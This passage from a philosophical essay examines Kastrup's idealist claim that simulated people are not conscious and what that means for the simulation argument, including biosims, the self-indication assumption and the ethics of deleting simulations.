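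That answer is consistent, but it doesn't explain why every smaller mind must look alive. Stephen also mentioned Thomas Campbell, an idealist who regards the physical world as a virtual reality within consciousness. Campbell thinks a mind could use a suitable computer as its avatar, much as our minds use bodies. Kastrup replied by repeating that logical possibility isn't the issue and that nobody has given him a good reason to believe it.

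Bekkers and Ciaunica also see the gap. They read Kastrup's case as empirical, in that every separate mind we know of goes with biology, so we take biology to be what separate minds look like. This doesn't rule out separate minds that look different, and they try to rule those out with a view they call Biological Idealism. They argue that a separate mind needs a boundary, and that boundaries wear away unless something keeps renewing them. Only autopoiesis can do this, the process by which a living system continually makes its own parts and its own boundary. An AI, like Kastrup's car, has no boundary of its own, because only convention settles whether it ends at the chip, the data centre or the power station.

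The argument is weakest where it goes from physical boundaries to mental ones. A granite boulder keeps its shape longer than any animal does without renewing its material, so a lasting boundary doesn't require life. Bekkers and Ciaunica need a boundary that the system makes for itself, but they don't really show that a private mind must have one. They give a clearer reason than Kastrup does for connecting minds with metabolism, but they concede that analytic idealism doesn't logically rule out a non-biological subject.

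Their own view doesn't rule out a conscious silicon machine either. A machine that truly built and maintained itself from raw materials would qualify, and they would call it a new form of life. But if a posthuman civilisation's computer were alive in that sense, the private mind would belong to the computer and not to the people in its program, whose metabolism would still be only simulated.

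## If simulated people are not conscious, could we still be in a simulation?

If Kastrup is right that simulated people are not conscious, a living person outside the computer could still be connected to it and perceive only what it supplied. Neo, the hero of *The Matrix*, begins the film like this, lying in a pod.

### Brains outside the computer

Chalmers calls someone in Neo's position a biosim. In *Can We Prove the World Isn't a Simulation?*, an extract from his book *Reality+* published in Nautilus, he contrasts biosims with pure sims, whose brains are part of the program. Bostrom's simulated people are pure sims. A simulation can contain both kinds, as in the film, where Agent Smith, who hunts Neo, is software. Chalmers counts biosims as living in a simulation because everything they perceive comes from it and everything they do affects it.

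Kastrup's objection applies only to pure sims. A brain in a pod metabolises, so on his premises it can be the appearance of a private mind even if its nerves are connected to a computer. He isn't known to have discussed this case, but his cockpit comparison is compatible with it, since a pilot who sees only the dials can't tell whether a storm or a computer is moving them. In a 2022 Nautilus interview, *The Simulated World According to David Chalmers*, Chalmers suggests that anyone who thinks consciousness has to be biological should "retreat to the bio-sim hypothesis".

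So even on Kastrup's view, being conscious doesn't prove that we are outside a simulation. But Bostrom's argument depends on there being many simulated people, and Chalmers says it mainly supports pure simulations, because they are probably easier to make in large numbers. Brains are in limited supply and may be hard to connect, whereas a pure simulation only needs someone to start the program.

It may also be hard to fool a brain completely. Godfrey-Smith (2024), in *Simulation Scenarios Reply to Chalmers*, lists experiences he thinks virtual reality would struggle to reproduce, such as a skateboard crash, a hot shower, and breathing smoke too close to a fire. These involve the whole body, not just the eyes. Chalmers wonders whether the brain itself would have to be warmed and jolted, but he expects an advanced simulator would find a way around this.

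Godfrey-Smith (2023) assumes that biosims would take too many resources to create in large numbers. He also points out that the film's explanation, that machines keep people for electricity, makes no sense because the machines have to feed them. But a brain runs on only about 20 watts. Keeping 100 billion brains alive would take about 2 terawatts, around a tenth of the power humanity uses today. A civilisation with planet-sized computers could presumably supply many times that, even counting upkeep. Biosims are resource-intensive mainly by comparison with pure sims.

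Motive seems a bigger obstacle. Summers and Arvan argue that people who wanted a virtual life would choose to be rock stars or wizards and avoid lives full of boredom, illness and bereavement. A bored player can also quit a game, but the only exit we know of is death. They also doubt that people would be forced into such lives, because a civilisation would probably have to outgrow that sort of cruelty to survive long enough to have the technology. They call the resulting probability "immeasurably small", which is too confident, given how little anyone knows about what posthumans would want. They admit that some posthumans might want to find out how their ancestors lived.

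Even if there were a handful of biosims, they would give us little reason to think we are in a simulation. Bostrom says that a few brains in vats somewhere in an infinite universe would give us no serious reason to doubt that our own brains are in our skulls, as long as the proportion in vats was small enough.

If pure sims can act like people while feeling nothing, a simulator can build a world for biosims with fewer resources, using only one living brain and filling the rest of the world with software. The philosopher Grace Helton has argued that simulators might build many such "solipsistic" simulations because they are efficient or spare people from suffering. Chalmers replies in *The Simulation Hypothesis* that each of these worlds adds only one conscious being to the total. On Kastrup's premises, it would take 100 billion of them to match the number of people who have been born on Earth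 so far.

### What a small doubt does to the odds

Kastrup doesn't claim to have refuted the idea of conscious computers, so someone he has almost persuaded might still leave a 1% chance that simulated people are conscious. (This figure is an illustration and doesn't come from Kastrup.) As in the earlier example, there are a thousand simulated people for every original one. There is then a 99% chance that none of the simulated people are conscious and a 1% chance that all of them are.

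If the 1% stays fixed, the chance of being simulated is

0.01 × 1000/1001 + 0.99 × 0 ≈ 1%

According to the general rule in Chalmers's *Online Appendices for Reality+*, your confidence that you are simulated should equal the fraction of people like you whom you expect to be simulated.

Some philosophers would add a second rule, the self-indication assumption, which treats your existence as evidence for hypotheses on which there are more people you might be. *The Extremely Simple Explanation of the Self-Indication Assumption* uses the example of a coin toss that creates one person on heads and ten on tails. Under this rule, if you find that the toss created you, you should think tails ten times as likely as heads.

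Applied to simulations, it works like this:

1. If simulated people are conscious, there are 1,001 conscious people for every one there would be otherwise. That hypothesis gets a weight of 0.01 × 1,001 = 10.01.
2. The hypothesis that they feel nothing gets a weight of 0.99 × 1 = 0.99.
3. The weights add up to 11, and simulated people account for 10 of that. The chance of being one is 10/11, or about 91%.

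| Initial credence that simulated people are conscious | Chance of being simulated if that credence stays fixed | Chance under the self-indication assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 99% |
| 1% | 1% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.001% | 0.001% | 1% |

Philosophers disagree about the self-indication assumption. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that anyone who rejects it has to accept the doomsday argument, which predicts that humanity will die out fairly soon because otherwise we would be surprisingly early members of it. Critics of the assumption reply with the story of a presumptuous philosopher, who tells physicists not to test two theories of the universe because the one with a trillion times more people in it is bound to be right. If this reasoning is flawed, so is the calculation above, which could make someone who had never thought about brains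 or chips confident that chips can feel, simply because there would be more people if they could.

Bostrom's argument doesn't use this assumption. His indifference principle gives no extra weight to a hypothesis for containing more people.

However, *Simulation Expectation* (Thomas 2024) gives a way to reach 91% without the assumption. The first step is to suppose that you are not simulated and work out how many simulated people you would expect for each unsimulated one. Thomas proves, from a principle much like Bostrom's, that the odds that you are simulated are at least as high as this expected ratio, if you have no other relevant evidence. In Thomas's example, if you are not simulated, there is a 90% chance of no simulated people and a 10% chance of a hundred for each unsimulated person. The expected ratio is 10, so the odds are at least 10 to 1, which is a probability of at least about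 91%. A 1% chance of a thousand gives the same result.

The two calculations disagree because the 1% means something different in each. In the first, it is an overall credence. If conscious simulated people would outnumber the rest by a thousand to one, being unsimulated would be very unlikely, so someone who learned that they were unsimulated would have to cut their 1% to about 1 in 100,000. In Thomas's calculation, the 1% is the credence you have after supposing that you are unsimulated.

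Kastrup's doubt looks more like the kind Thomas needs. He reasons about brains, chips and water pipes as someone who takes himself to be an ordinary living man, so any doubt he has left rests on that assumption. If it were as high as 1%, he would have trouble resisting Thomas's conclusion. He could say that it is far lower, perhaps as low as the chance that his teapot is orbiting Saturn. At one in a million, a thousand simulated people for every original one would give only about a 0.1% chance of being simulated. But Bostrom expects far more simulations than that, and the more there are, the smaller the doubt has to be to keep that chance low.

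### Could an unconscious person report being conscious?

An accurate simulation of a brain would also reproduce what the person says. If the program copies every process that leads you to say that your tooth hurts, the simulated figure will say so too. Kastrup readily imagines a kidney simulated down to its molecules, so he has no obvious reason to deny that a program could do this. On his premises, the thousand simulated histories would then be full of figures who say they are conscious, including some who argue that simulated people are not. This raises the question of how you know that you aren't one of them.

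One answer is that you can't be one of the simulated people, because you feel pain when your tooth hurts, while a simulated figure only produces the words. A patient under general anaesthetic can't notice being unconscious, but that gives a patient who is awake and in pain no reason to doubt being conscious. Kastrup would presumably say something similar, since he treats experience as the one thing we know exists. It is also doubtful that the simulated figures are mistaken about anything. If belief requires consciousness, they have no beliefs, and their reports are sincere only in the sense that nothing in the program marks them as false. In that case, there is no group of deceived people that you could belong to.

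The opposite answer starts from how we come to make such reports. A commenter on Mogensen's paper argues that introspection would give a simulated brain the same beliefs about its experience as the original brain. If so, the process that leads you to judge that you are in pain would lead you to the same judgment without any pain. In the example, that process is wrong a thousand times for every time it is right. Similarly, you can't learn the temperature from a thermometer stuck at 20°C, even if the room happens to be at 20°C. Functionalists can use this to argue that simulated brains must be conscious, because otherwise we seem to be right about our own experience only by luck.

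Kastrup can deny that it is luck. In his view, a living brain is what the experience looks like from outside, so the report comes from the pain, and the simulation copies only the pattern. The first answer still seems better, because people don't infer that they are in pain from hearing themselves say so.

But that answer establishes only that we are conscious. Kastrup also needs the premise that simulated people are not, and having a toothache doesn't show that. Barta (2024), in *Zombies in the Basement?*, argues that we know only what it is like to be made of whatever we are made of, and that if we are in a simulation, we are wrong about what that is. Barta even suggests that consciousness might exist only in simulations, with the unsimulated world inhabited by "zombies", beings that behave like us but feel nothing. Barta concludes that our being conscious is no evidence either way about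 whether we are in a simulation. That gives a bare possibility too much weight, and Kastrup's teapot is a good reply to it. Still, someone can be certain of being in pain without knowing which kinds of thing can feel pain.

### Is it wrong to delete a simulated person?

In his January 2023 essay, Kastrup counts the ethics and rights of AI entities among "problems that do not exist". He compares AI systems to nuclear power plants. We take safety precautions with both, he says, but nobody discusses the rights of a power plant.

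He doesn't mention simulated people there, but the same view seems to apply to them. If they have no inner lives, nobody can benefit them by creating a billion of them or harm them by deleting them, and no one feels hunger in a simulated famine. There might be other reasons to object, such as the wasted electricity or the effect on people who enjoy watching, but none would concern the welfare of the simulated people. Biosims would keep all their rights, because they are living people.

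This would also remove the scruples that Bostrom thinks might stop posthumans from running ancestor simulations. If they agreed with Kastrup, they could simulate the Black Death and believe that no one in the simulation was suffering. Chalmers notes that ethical simulators might well prefer unconscious inhabitants for this reason, but he doubts that they could create them. He finds it harder to rule out zombies that match us only in behaviour.

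Chalmers agrees with Kastrup that consciousness is what chiefly matters here. In *Précis of Reality+*, he says that zombies have no moral status but that a conscious being without emotions would have full moral status. He was less sure in the Future of Life Institute interview *David Chalmers on Reality+* (2022), where he allowed that planning and reasoning might matter morally even without consciousness. If he had to kill either a conscious being or an unconscious one that behaved the same way, he would kill the unconscious one, and he has no objection to shooting the characters in today's video games.

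He disagrees with Kastrup about simulated brains, which he expects to be conscious much as we are. He told Nautilus that simulated people therefore "matter just as much" as anyone else, and he called the contrary view a kind of "bio-chauvinism". He thinks it would be wrong to create them and switch them off indiscriminately, or to kill five of them to save one unsimulated human.

If Kastrup is right, Chalmers's answer in that last case lets a human being die to save five pieces of software, but if Chalmers is right, Kastrup's view would permit killing on an enormous scale. Someone unsure which of them to believe could multiply the number of simulated deaths by the chance that simulated people are conscious. Counting only deaths, killing five simulated people to save one human is worse than letting the human die if that chance exceeds one in five, and at 1% it clearly isn't. But at the same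 1%, deleting a simulation with 8 billion inhabitants to free up some memory would cause an expected 80 million deaths. Kastrup would reject the 1% and say that we don't have to take precautions for everything we can't disprove, or we would have to worry about switching off our phones.
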